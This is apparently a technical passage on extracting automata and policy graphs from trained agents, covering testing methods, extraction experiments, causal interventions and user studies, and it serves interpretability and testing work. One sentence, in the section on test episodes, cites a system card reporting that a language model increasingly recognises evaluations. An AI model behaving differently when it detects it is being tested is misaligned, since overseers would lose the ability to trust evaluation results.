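A trained network can also have a state that no test reaches. Suppose the key-and-door agent is a network that forgets it has a key after passing 50 empty cells in a row. From then on it behaves as if it had no key, so it walks past the next door. Otherwise it follows the six-row table. An exact automaton for this agent needs 51 states, one for "no key" and 50 for "has key", with one "has key" state for each number of empty cells since the last key, from 0 to 49.

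Suppose also that corridors have 125 cells, and that each cell is empty with probability 0.8, holds a key with probability 0.1 and holds a door with probability 0.1. The agent departs from the two-state table only when a key comes first, then at least 50 empty cells, then another key or a door. A corridor has 74 positions where the first key could lie, so the expected number of departures per episode is

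$$0.1\left(74 \times 0.8^{50} - \sum_{m=51}^{124} 0.8^m\right) \approx 0.0001,$$

where the sum removes empty stretches that run to the end of the corridor. The agent therefore forgets visibly in about one episode in 10,000.

Angluin's scheme tests the first proposed automaton on 369 random episodes if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. If the agent forgets a key in 0.01% of episodes, the probability that this happens in none of the 369 is $0.9999^{369}$, or about 96%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 30,000 episodes. The PAC guarantee still holds, because an automaton that leaves out the forgetting has an error of 0.01%, far below the permitted 1%. But an agent that runs 100,000 episodes a day would forget a key about ten times a day.

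### Tests built from the automaton

Unlike random testing, the W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed for checking finite-state machines, uses the automaton to build its tests. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), if a black box passes these tests and has no more states than the automaton, it matches the automaton on every possible input.

Muškardin describes tests with three parts: a prefix that takes the automaton through one of its transitions, a middle part of arbitrary inputs, and an ending that distinguishes between states. For the two-state table, the prefixes are e, k, d, ke, kk and kd, one for each row. The ending is always d, because the agent opens a door in one state and walks past it in the other. If the agent has at most two states, the tests need no middle part, and passing six tests of two or three observations proves that the agent follows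 the table on every history.

If the agent may have three states, the middle part can be empty or a single observation, which gives 24 tests. For the two-state automaton that L* proposed for the three-key agent, these tests include k, k, d, d, which exposes the mistake. If the agent may have 51 states, the middle part can be up to 49 observations long, and there are about $2 \times 10^{24}$ tests.

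Some limit of this kind is unavoidable because a machine can match the specification for as long as the longest test and then behave differently, as Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. They also consider a small limit on the number of states unrealistic, since one extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double that number. Instead they assume that every state lies within a fixed number of steps of a state that the tester knows how to reach. They prove that the W-method and several of its relatives already cover all such machines. For the two-state table, the 78 tests that cover agents with up to four states also cover agents with up to 22, as long as every state is within two observations of the start or of the state reached by observing k. This result doesn't help with the forgetful agent, because its last "has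 key" state is 49 empty cells from the first.

Testers often use a variant called Random-W, which needs fewer tests. It goes to each state of the automaton, takes a random walk from there and adds a randomly chosen ending. It gives no guarantee, but it visits every known state, while purely random tests may rarely reach some of them. Random-W would almost certainly miss the forgetting too, because a uniformly random walk over three symbols hardly ever contains 50 empty cells in a row. A tester who suspects that the agent's memory fades could repeat each of the table's four loops 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 times, and then present a door. That takes 28 tests, and one of them, a key followed by 64 empty cells and a door, reveals the forgetting.

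### Counterexamples to automata that had passed

Muškardin and colleagues tested whether guided tests find mistakes that other methods miss, first in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) and then in Muškardin's thesis. They trained recurrent networks with two layers of 50 units on the seven Tomita languages, until each network classified all its training and test strings correctly. They then ran L* on each network with three substitutes for the equivalence query: Weiss and colleagues' search through the network's memory, the random tests Mayr and Yovine used, and guided tests. Each run had a limit of 500 seconds. The table gives the number of states in the final automaton, then the number of counterexamples L* received.

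| Language | States, guided tests | States, random tests | States, memory search | Counterexamples, guided tests | Counterexamples, random tests | Counterexamples, memory search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 25 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 44 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3,945 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4,953 | 32 | 5 | 115 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 15,084 | 318 | 11,975 | 121 | 6 | 67 |
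| 7 | 33 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The languages need at most five states. The extra states arise because the networks, despite their perfect test scores, misclassify some strings. L* never produces an automaton with more states than an exact one needs, so no automaton with fewer than 3,945 states can match the third network on every string.

A larger automaton could still be wrong on inputs that a smaller one gets right, so Muškardin also compared the methods round by round. In a separate run on the third language, L* soon learned the correct five-state automaton for the language with both random and guided tests. Finding an input on which this automaton and the network disagreed took 33,929 random tests but only 1,428 guided ones. (The random figure exceeds what the PAC formula allows at the thesis's stated $\varepsilon = 0.001$, so this run probably used a stricter setting.) Each later disagreement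 took at most 124 guided tests to find, because the automaton now had more states from which to start tests. L* reached 431 states with guided tests but stopped at 46 with random ones.

If the five-state automaton and the network first disagree on the 33,929th random string, they probably agree on more than 99.99% of such strings. The automaton is then an excellent description of the network's behavior on random strings, and is far more readable than one with 431 states. But it is useless for finding inputs that make the network fail, because it contains none of the network's mistakes.

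The difference was larger for balanced parentheses with letters in between. Only two of the 28 symbols are parentheses, so a uniformly random string of 20 symbols contains 1.4 parentheses on average. Random tests with strings of 4 to 20 symbols, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$ found only two counterexamples, after 8 and 2,163 tests, before accepting the automaton. Random-W found six more, after 15 to 354 tests each. A second guided method, which mostly picks symbols that change the automaton's state, needed between 1 and 14 tests and found strings as short as ((()p)). It also took at most a few hundredths of a second to refute an automaton that the search through the network's memory had accepted. Muškardin concludes that a PAC guarantee can create "a false sense of security" if the test distribution does not match how people will use the system.

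### Which assumptions fail, and how it shows

A network on a computer always has finitely many states, so if the finite-memory assumption fails in practice, the learned automaton keeps growing. Muškardin saw this at TAYSIR, a 2023 competition in extracting simple models from trained recurrent networks and transformers. Five of the eleven networks in the classification track matched automata with two to nine states, although stronger tests raised one of these from eight states to ten. For another network, enlarging the automaton from 200 states to 7,708 reduced the error on unseen strings only from 0.12% to 0.075%. An 18-state automaton for a different network had an error of just 0.0002%, but guided tests kept finding counterexamples and the automaton grew sharply. Muškardin found no meaningful structure in one network, where further learning didn't improve accuracy.

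Another sign is agreement that falls as episodes get longer. The two-state table never disagrees with the forgetful agent in corridors of up to 51 cells. It disagrees at least once in 0.01% of episodes with 125 cells, 0.13% of those with 1,000 cells and 1.4% of those with 10,000. A single average over short episodes would hide this trend. It also occurs in practice: Adriaensen and Maene's transformers began to disagree with the extracted machine around the 45th symbol. Agreement doesn't always fall, though. The recurrent networks in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* were trained only on short strings but were often right on every test string of up to 1,000 symbols.

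A deployed agent's behaviour may not stay fixed during the recording, because its provider may update the model or edit the prompt. Suppose a new version that never opens doors replaces the key-and-door agent halfway through a log. The learned automaton will open doors half the time when it has a key, although neither version behaved that way. An analyst can detect the change by splitting the log by date and comparing the action frequencies in each state. With L*, the analyst can instead repeat early queries at the end of the run.

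**Test episodes should resemble those in deployment.** Suppose the analyst tested the forgetful agent in the corridors above, but its owner deploys it in a building where each cell is empty with probability 0.95, and keys and doors are equally common. The share of episodes with a disagreement rises from 0.01% to about 11% for the same agent and automaton. With language models, test episodes may also fail to represent deployment because the test itself may change the behaviour. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs that the model recognises evaluations.

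**Distinguishable and reachable states.** A network's action probabilities usually vary slightly with its history, so many of its states are nearly equivalent. The sign of this is that the automaton gains states whenever the log grows, as Alergia's did on the larger logs of language-model agents. Reachability is harder to check because the log has no record of states the agent never entered. One remedy is to force some random actions and then let the agent continue, as Koul and colleagues did in Atari games. This shows what the agent does in unfamiliar situations, but not how often it will encounter them.

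### Four measures of agreement

An automaton can do well on one measure of agreement and badly on another. For example, we can compare the forgetful agent in its original corridors with the two-state table and with a single-state automaton. The single-state automaton has a loop for every pair of observation and action that the agent ever produces. To choose actions, it picks the agent's more common choices, so it takes every key and walks past every door. To predict the agent's return, it uses the frequencies in the log, where the agent opens 48% of doors. Each open door earns a reward of 1.

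| Measure | One state | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| Replay fitness | 1 | 0.99997 |
| Fidelity per step, on the agent's own episodes | 90% | 99.9999% |
| Own episodes without any disagreement | almost none | 99.99% |
| Fidelity at keys and doors, with every empty cell repeated ten times | 67% | 85% |
| Predicted return (the agent's is 6.0) | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The one-state automaton scores higher on replay fitness than the two-state table, although it is the worse model. It permits every step the agent takes, in any order, so it can follow any episode to the end. The two-state table has no transition for walking past a door while carrying a key, so it fails on the rare episodes in which the agent does this by mistake. Cho and colleagues prove that merging states never removes a transition, so merging can't lower replay fitness on the episodes used for learning. A tester can detect a permissive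 automaton only by also replaying false traces, such as real ones with their steps shuffled, and counting how many the automaton rejects.

Per-step fidelity overstates how closely the one-state automaton matches the agent, because four fifths of the cells are empty and any automaton gets those right. Scoring whole episodes instead of single steps corrects this. The two-state table has a serious flaw that appears only on the perturbed histories. When the empty stretches are ten times as long, the agent forgets nearly four times per episode, and the table is wrong at 15% of keys and doors.

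Both automata predict the return correctly, but the one-state automaton, which has no memory, does so only because the average it takes from the log is correct for these corridors. If every door had a second door directly behind it, the agent would open about 24% of doors, but the one-state automaton would still predict 48%. A correct predicted return is therefore weak evidence that an automaton has the agent's structure, unless the prediction also holds in environments that the log doesn't cover.

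### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994) argued that extraction can produce automata that are artefacts of the method. Two memory vectors belong to the same state only if the network gives the same outputs after both, whatever inputs follow. Methods that divide the memory space into regions treat nearby vectors as equivalent, an assumption that fails if the network amplifies small differences.

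In one of Kolen's examples, the memory is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the number doubles and loses its whole part, and the output is A, B or C depending on which third of the interval the number is in. Two numbers that start 0.001 apart are 0.512 apart after nine steps. However finely an observer divides the interval, numbers from the same piece soon produce different outputs, so the extracted machine appears random even though the rule is deterministic. Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network with three memory units. A thousand starting points within a distance of 0.01 had split between the network's two outputs by step 17, and by step 50 they had spread across the whole region that its memory visits.

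Kolen's other argument uses a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left, which produces runs of r followed by runs of l of nearly equal length. The patterns from wheels of all speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because recognising it requires counting to arbitrarily large numbers. This language is context-free, one level up in the Chomsky hierarchy. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language becomes context-sensitive, the next level up. The wheels are the same, so Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from the observer.

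Casey's theorem answers part of the objection about amplified differences, because a network that computes reliably despite noise has separate regions of state space to find. But a trained network is not guaranteed to be robust in this sense. In some of Blair and Pollack's networks, the number of extracted states kept rising as the grid got finer, as one would expect from Kolen's argument.

L* avoids this part of the objection because it never assumes that nearby memory vectors are equivalent. It separates histories by how the agent responds to later observations, which is Kolen's own definition of a state. If the network is chaotic, L* will keep finding new states instead of returning a small and misleading machine.

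Kolen's wheel example is harder to dismiss, because every method needs an abstraction map, and a different map can give a different automaton. But the example depends on combining many wheels. A wheel with a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of pattern, which a small automaton can recognise. The argument therefore applies most directly to logs that pool many different agents. For one agent with a fixed set of symbols, the smallest exact automaton is a property of the agent, even though the analyst chose the symbols.

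Kolen also allows that an engineer may discard the network and keep the automaton. In that case, it doesn't matter whether the automaton describes the network correctly.

### When training produces the states

Extraction would be easier to trust if agents reliably learned the states of their task. Allchin (2026) tested this in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, using environments that are hidden automata. At each step, a symbol moves the automaton to its next state. The agent picks the symbol half the time, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees the symbols and the time remaining but never the state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the last state is accepting.

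Because Allchin knows the automaton, the best possible success rate follows from working backwards. With $r$ steps left in state $q$, it is

$$V(q,r) = \tfrac12 \max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_a\, V(\delta(q,a), r-1),$$

where $V(q,0)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest. In the parity task, the agent has to end with an even number of 1s. An agent that tracks the parity can always choose the right last symbol when it has control, and succeeds half the time when it doesn't, so the best rate is 0.75. Random play succeeds with probability 0.5, which is 67% of the best.

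Allchin trained a linear classifier to read the state from the network's features, to test whether the agent had learned it. Separate supervised training confirmed that the networks, with 128 memory units, could represent the state. Agents trained with a weak algorithm (A2C) scored no better than random play on parity, and the classifier did hardly better than chance, even after five times as much training. A stronger algorithm (PPO) reached about 80% of the best rate. On tasks that require counting modulo $k$, PPO's score fell from 97% for $k=2$ to 46% for $k=11$.

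Allchin found that a permutation automaton is a warning sign, visible before training, that the agent may miss the state. In such an automaton, no symbol ever leads from two different states to the same one, so the agent can never safely discard earlier information. Parity is a permutation automaton, but the key-and-door table is not, because a key always leads to "has key" and a door always leads to "no key". Allchin trained agents with PPO on 153 new random automata with three to seven states. An agent counted as missing the state if the classifier achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state.

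| Hidden automaton | Number | State missing | State present, reward low | State present, reward high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

A likely reason is that random symbols hide the effect of earlier choices. In the parity task, a single random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely, so the reward gives no information about whether an earlier action was good. Allchin proves that under certain conditions this learning signal shrinks at least as fast as $0.5^s$, where $s$ is the number of steps still to come. With ten steps left, less than a thousandth of the signal remains. The proof assumes that the agent's later actions don't respond to what happens in between, so it doesn't show that learning is impossible.

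Muškardin's results fit this pattern. Only the fifth and sixth Tomita languages have permutation automata, and the two largest extracted automata came from networks trained on those languages. But two cases are weak evidence, and these networks learned from labelled strings rather than rewards.

Among the random automata, a high reward was good evidence that an agent had learned the state, although Allchin is right that it isn't proof. Agents reached at least 85% of the best rate on 28 of the automata, and the state was missing in only two of those cases. A low reward was much less informative, since some agents had learned the state and still played badly.

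The agents that play badly despite having the state also show a difference between white-box and black-box extraction. On a task where strings must end in 101, Allchin edited the networks' memory to represent a different state and checked whether the action changed accordingly. It did in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. In two of the five runs, the edit had no more effect than a random one. A white-box method might find several states in such a network's memory. L* would merge any states that never affect an action, and the result would correctly describe the agent's behaviour.

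Allchin also ran the test on small language models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On counters with $k \geq 3$, the models recovered 48% to 62% of the state information on inputs of 8 symbols, but 13% to 25% on inputs of 24. An automaton that matches one of these models over 8 steps therefore needs a separate test over 24.

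## Using the automaton to explain and predict behaviour

The key-and-door agent's six-row table shows that the agent opens doors only when it has a key. Automata for real agents are rarely this small, and the Atari policies showed that the smallest equivalent machine can be harder to read than a larger one. To explain an agent's behaviour, an analyst usually has to simplify the graph further or compute answers from it.

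### Abstract policy graphs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build an abstract policy graph by grouping states that the agent treats alike. Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action, and each arrow gives the probability of moving to another group. The graph is therefore a Markov chain of the agent and its environment together.

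The algorithm starts from recorded transitions and a list of yes-or-no features, and first makes one group for each action. In every group $c$ it then computes the importance of each feature $f$,

$$I_f(c) = \big(q_{f0} - q_{f1}\big)\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}},$$

where $p_{f0}$ and $p_{f1}$ are the shares of states in the group without and with the feature, and $q_{f0}$ and $q_{f1}$ are the average values of those states. A state's value is the total reward that the agent can expect from there. The algorithm splits the group with the largest importance (ignoring the sign) on that feature, and repeats this until no importance exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. The method needs the agent's value function, so black-box access isn't enough.

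Suppose the key-and-door agent receives a reward of −1 per step, and "has key" is one of the features. Among the states where it walks, the average value is −6 without a key and −2 with one. If it has a key in half of them, the importance is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ the group splits. If it has a key in only 1% of them, the importance is about 0.4 and the group does not split, although the key makes the same difference to the average value. The method can also merge states on quite different routes if they share the same action and value.

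An analyst can use the finished graph to see which features matter in a given state, because the splits that produced the state's group list all of them. The analyst can also follow the arrows to predict the agent's next actions. Topin and Veloso tested both uses on an invented production task, where an agent has to make one item out of others. In one graph, a node contained exactly the states in which the agent had items 2 and 3, and the action for that node was to make item 1. Those were its ingredients, so a person could check the policy against the recipe.

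With 15 items, the algorithm correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time after seeing a tenth of the states. Most features are probably unimportant in any one state, so this result may be less impressive than it sounds. Forecasts were consistently right when the environment was deterministic. Otherwise, they became gradually less accurate the further ahead they went.

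The number of states in this task doubles with every item, from 32 with 5 items to about a billion with 30. The graph grew more slowly than the number of items. Topin and Veloso suggest that its size depends on how many actions it takes to finish the task.

The result may not carry over to agents that can do things in many different orders. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) built a policy graph for each robot in a team from 100 episodes. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the graphs had 1,274 nodes in total.

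### Answering questions from predicates

An analyst can fix a set of predicates in advance, instead of letting an algorithm choose the splits, and make every combination that occurs a node. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) does this for Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook and deliver soup. It uses ten predicates, covering things such as what each agent is holding, the state of the pot and the way to the nearest dish, with about 37 million possible combinations. The paper adapts a 2017 method by Hayes and Shah to answer three questions about an agent.

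**"What will you do when X holds?"** The algorithm averages over all recorded states that satisfy X:

$$P(a \mid X) = \frac{\sum_{s \in X} P(a \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s \in X} P(s)}.$$

If no recorded state matches the query, the method uses the most similar one, and if nothing is similar enough it gives every action the same probability. An agent that holds a soup and faces the delivery counter will most likely put the soup down there. But averaging over matching states can hide the agent's use of memory. If the predicates leave out the key, the answer for the key-and-door agent at a door might be "open it half the time".

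**"When do you do *a*?"** The algorithm lists every state in which *a* is the most likely action. These lists get long, so Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shorten them with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which finds a minimal logical formula that is true of the listed states and false of the others. For a simulated rescue team, the formula for when a drone rescues a victim also mentioned whether a ground robot had detected a fire, which is irrelevant. They then restricted the formula to robots and features that matter for the task, which made the answers shorter and included the cooperation that a rescue requires. But the analyst decides which robots and features matter, so the answer partly describes the rules of the task rather than the agent.

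To answer "Why did you not do a?", the algorithm looks for similar states in which the agent usually does a, and lists the differences. The paper calls this output "arguably not an explanation". In its example, an agent with a dish in its hands does not move up. In a similar state where it does move up, the nearest soup is directly above it. The two states differ in four predicates, and the graph can't show which of them accounts for the change in action, so the comparison doesn't establish that the agent goes where the soup is.

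The paper tested the graphs by using them to choose actions for surrogate agents. Surrogates that sampled from the recorded probabilities behaved much like the originals. Surrogates that always took the most likely action scored higher than the originals in two kitchens but failed in another. In a kitchen where neither agent could make soup alone, the surrogates needed a predicate for the partner's location. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that if a surrogate outperforms the original agent, the graph has captured a different policy, which is a reason to doubt it.

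They also show why low uncertainty about the next action is a poor measure of a graph. Suppose an agent sees a yellow light half the time, a red light 45% of the time and a green light 5% of the time. It goes up at green and left at yellow, and at red it goes left, right or down at random. It earns a reward for going up at green and a penalty for going up at red. A graph that merges yellow with green leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty about the action, and one that merges yellow with red leaves 1.15 bits. The first graph scores better on this measure, but only the second shows that the agent always goes up at green.

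Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues extend policy graphs to longer-term "why" questions. The analyst lists possible desires, such as delivering soup, and computes from the graph how likely the agent is to fulfil each one from each state. The analyst attributes an intention to the agent where this probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and explains an action by how much it raises or lowers the probability. With a low threshold, the analyst can answer nearly every question but is wrong more often. An intention in this sense is only a forecast that the agent will fulfil a desire, so the definition would also apply to a simple machine that reliably produced the same result.

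### Chains learned from language-model agents

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have a language model name the categories instead of writing predicates by hand. In ATLAS, each step of a run becomes a pair of labels, one for the type of action and one for what its output revealed. The last step also gets a label for success or failure. For each of the 12 test machines, Alergia learns one Markov chain from 20 runs of at most 20 steps each.

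The chains are too large to read at a glance because the agent explores a lot before it acts decisively. ATLAS offers two ways to shrink them. One keeps only the states on a path from the start to success and removes loops, which reduced one chain from 57 states to 7. The other keeps the $k$ most likely transitions out of each state, drops every state that can no longer reach success, and merges states that can reach one another. This reduced another chain from 41 states to 7, but one of the merged groups contained a step that mattered for success. Both methods keep only routes to success, so an analyst needs the full chain to see how often the agent fails and where it gets stuck.

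Twenty runs are enough to find the common steps and the main branches. A behaviour that occurs in 10% of runs will appear at least once with probability 88%. But a behaviour that never appears in the 20 runs could still occur in up to 14% of runs, at 95% confidence. The probabilities on the arrows are rough, since 20 runs contain at most 400 steps, an average of about seven per state in the 57-state chain. With so little data, Alergia also merges states with the same label unless they differ greatly, so the chains may leave out some of the agent's memory.

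Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also tested whether the chains could help weaker models do the same tasks. A small model attempted each machine five times under each of five conditions, for 60 runs per condition. A program extracted the "common path" hint, which listed the most common steps to success, from the chain. A large language model used the chain to write the advice in the strategy and the guide. In the step-by-step condition, a program tracked the small model's position in the chain and suggested one action at a time.

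| Hints | Successes, 8-billion-parameter model | Machines solved | Successes, 14-billion-parameter model | Machines solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 60 | 2 | 1 of 60 | 1 |
| Common path | 1 of 60 | 1 | 7 of 60 | 2 |
| Short strategy | 5 of 60 | 1 | 7 of 60 | 2 |
| Longer guide | 5 of 60 | 1 | 13 of 60 | 4 |
| Step by step | 17 of 60 | 4 | 23 of 60 | 6 |

Step-by-step hints clearly worked best. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain that small models fail to track their position in a longer plan, and the chain tracks it for them. The fixed common path seems to have hurt the smaller model, but the difference was two runs, which could easily be chance, and the same hint helped the larger model.

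The 60 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because attempts on the same machine tend to succeed or fail together. The smaller model went from solving two machines to solving four, but it no longer solved one of the original two. The step-by-step condition also included checks for repetition and dead ends, which may have helped by themselves. The chain came from runs on the same machines, so the experiment shows that it preserves enough of a solution for a weaker model to repeat it, but not whether it would help on a new machine. It would also be useful to test the small models with steps copied directly from a successful log.

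### What follows what, and what causes what

In one ATLAS chain, a particular check leads to success within two steps 40% of the time, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues infer that its result is probably important to the agent. They may be right, but a chain learned from recordings contains only the order and frequency of events, so it can't rule out that the agent would have continued in the same way whatever the check returned.

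The explanations in the 2025 paper by Boggess and colleagues have a similar problem. They use the word "must" whenever one task was completed before another in every recorded episode, but that order could be either a requirement of the task or just the one the robots happened to follow.

Finding out what drives an agent requires changing one thing and seeing what happens. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, do this in small simulated worlds, without looking inside the agent. In one world, a reward lies at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze with a floor of grass or sand. They trained one agent in mazes where the floor always matched the side of the reward, and another in all four combinations of floor and side. In the matched mazes, both agents found a reward on the left 99.6% of the time. An automaton learned from these runs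 would be practically the same for both agents.

They then moved the reward without changing the floor. The second agent still found it 99.6% of the time, but the first went to the correct side only about half the time, because it had been following the floor. Let $p_{\text{match}}$ be the probability that the agent goes left when the reward is on the left and the floor matches it, and $p_{\text{clash}}$ the same probability when the floor points right. In the recordings the floor always matches, so they give only $p_{\text{match}}$. When the experimenters place the reward on the left themselves, both floors are equally likely, and the agent goes left with probability

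$$\frac{p_{\text{match}} + p_{\text{clash}}}{2}.$$

Mazes with the reward on the left and a floor that points right never occur in the recordings, so $p_{\text{clash}}$ cannot be estimated from recordings, however many there are. For the first agent, $p_{\text{match}}$ is 0.996 and the measured average is 0.536, so the agent goes left in such mazes only about 8% of the time.

Another experiment involves a key and a door that is sometimes already open. One agent reached the reward in 97% of runs in which it took the key and in 99% of runs in which it didn't. If the symbols recorded only the key and the reward, Alergia would merge the two cases, and the key would appear to make no difference. When Déletang and colleagues controlled whether the agent got the key, it reached the reward 98% of the time with it and 50% without it. This effect isn't visible in the recordings because the agent almost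 always took the key when the door was closed.

Interventions can also show where an agent stores information. Two agents saw a cue at the start of a wide corridor and had to turn left or right at the end. Both turned correctly at least 97% of the time, although only one had any internal memory. The other walked along the wall on the correct side, using its position as a reminder. When the experimenters pushed the agents to the opposite wall halfway, the one with memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time, while the other succeeded at most 11% of the time.

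L* has an advantage in explaining behaviour because each membership query is an intervention on what the agent observes. A Mealy machine learned this way supports claims about how the agent's actions depend on its observations, but only for differences that the input symbols capture. If one symbol means "reward on the left, with the matching floor", no query can separate the effect of the reward from that of the floor. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to think of the right hypothesis first, and that this is laborious.

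### Whether people predict agents better with a graph

Several user studies have tested graphs of this kind. The most direct is *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023). Their method, CAPS, groups states with a decision tree and labels each group with user-written phrases, such as "moving left slowly". They showed 163 online workers a scene from Mountain Car, in which a car must get out of a valley, and asked what the agent would do next. Each worker saw either no graph, a Topin–Veloso graph, a graph with pictures made by an older method, or a CAPS graph.

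The two papers by Boggess and colleagues compare ways of explaining the behaviour of robot teams. In the 2022 study, 116 people used either an animation or a chart showing which robot does which task and when. They then used answers to questions, either with or without the relevance filter. In the 2025 study, 20 people used either side-by-side policy graphs or diagrams showing which tasks come before others and which robots do them.

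| Study | What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | no graph (33 people) | 3% |
| | Topin–Veloso graph (39) | 28% |
| | graph with pictures (45) | 47% |
| | CAPS graph with phrases (46) | 87% |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2022 | animation | 45% |
| | chart | 90% |
| | unfiltered answers | 38% |
| | filtered answers | 87% |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2025 | policy graphs | 52% |
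| | task-order diagrams | 71% |

The 3% in the first row makes the graphs look more helpful than they were. The car has three actions, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. People did much worse than that because the best strategy, backing up the left slope to gain momentum, is counter-intuitive. The Topin–Veloso graph only brought them to about the level of guessing. Most of the benefit seems to come from labels that people can understand.

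Even the 87% partly measures how easy the graph is to read, because Liu and colleagues told participants which node matched the scene before asking about the action. Participants only had to find the most likely arrow out of that node. The study also covered only one task and three scenes.

In a second study by Liu and colleagues, about 50 students could also ask "what if" questions about the agent. For Mountain Car, 21 of 44 felt more confident afterwards that they understood the agent, and 8 felt less confident. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much the graph contributed to these changes, and greater confidence does not show that students could predict the agent's behaviour correctly.

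The studies by Boggess and colleagues gave every group an explanation, so they show which format works better but not how much any format helps. In the 2025 study, policy graphs were the worse format. People had to compare several graphs to work out which robots cooperated, and each robot's most likely sequence of tasks may not be part of the team's most likely plan.

All of these graphs and diagrams describe observed states or tasks. None of the participants used a machine with memory states, like those L* or Alergia produces. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have so far only planned user studies of their chains.
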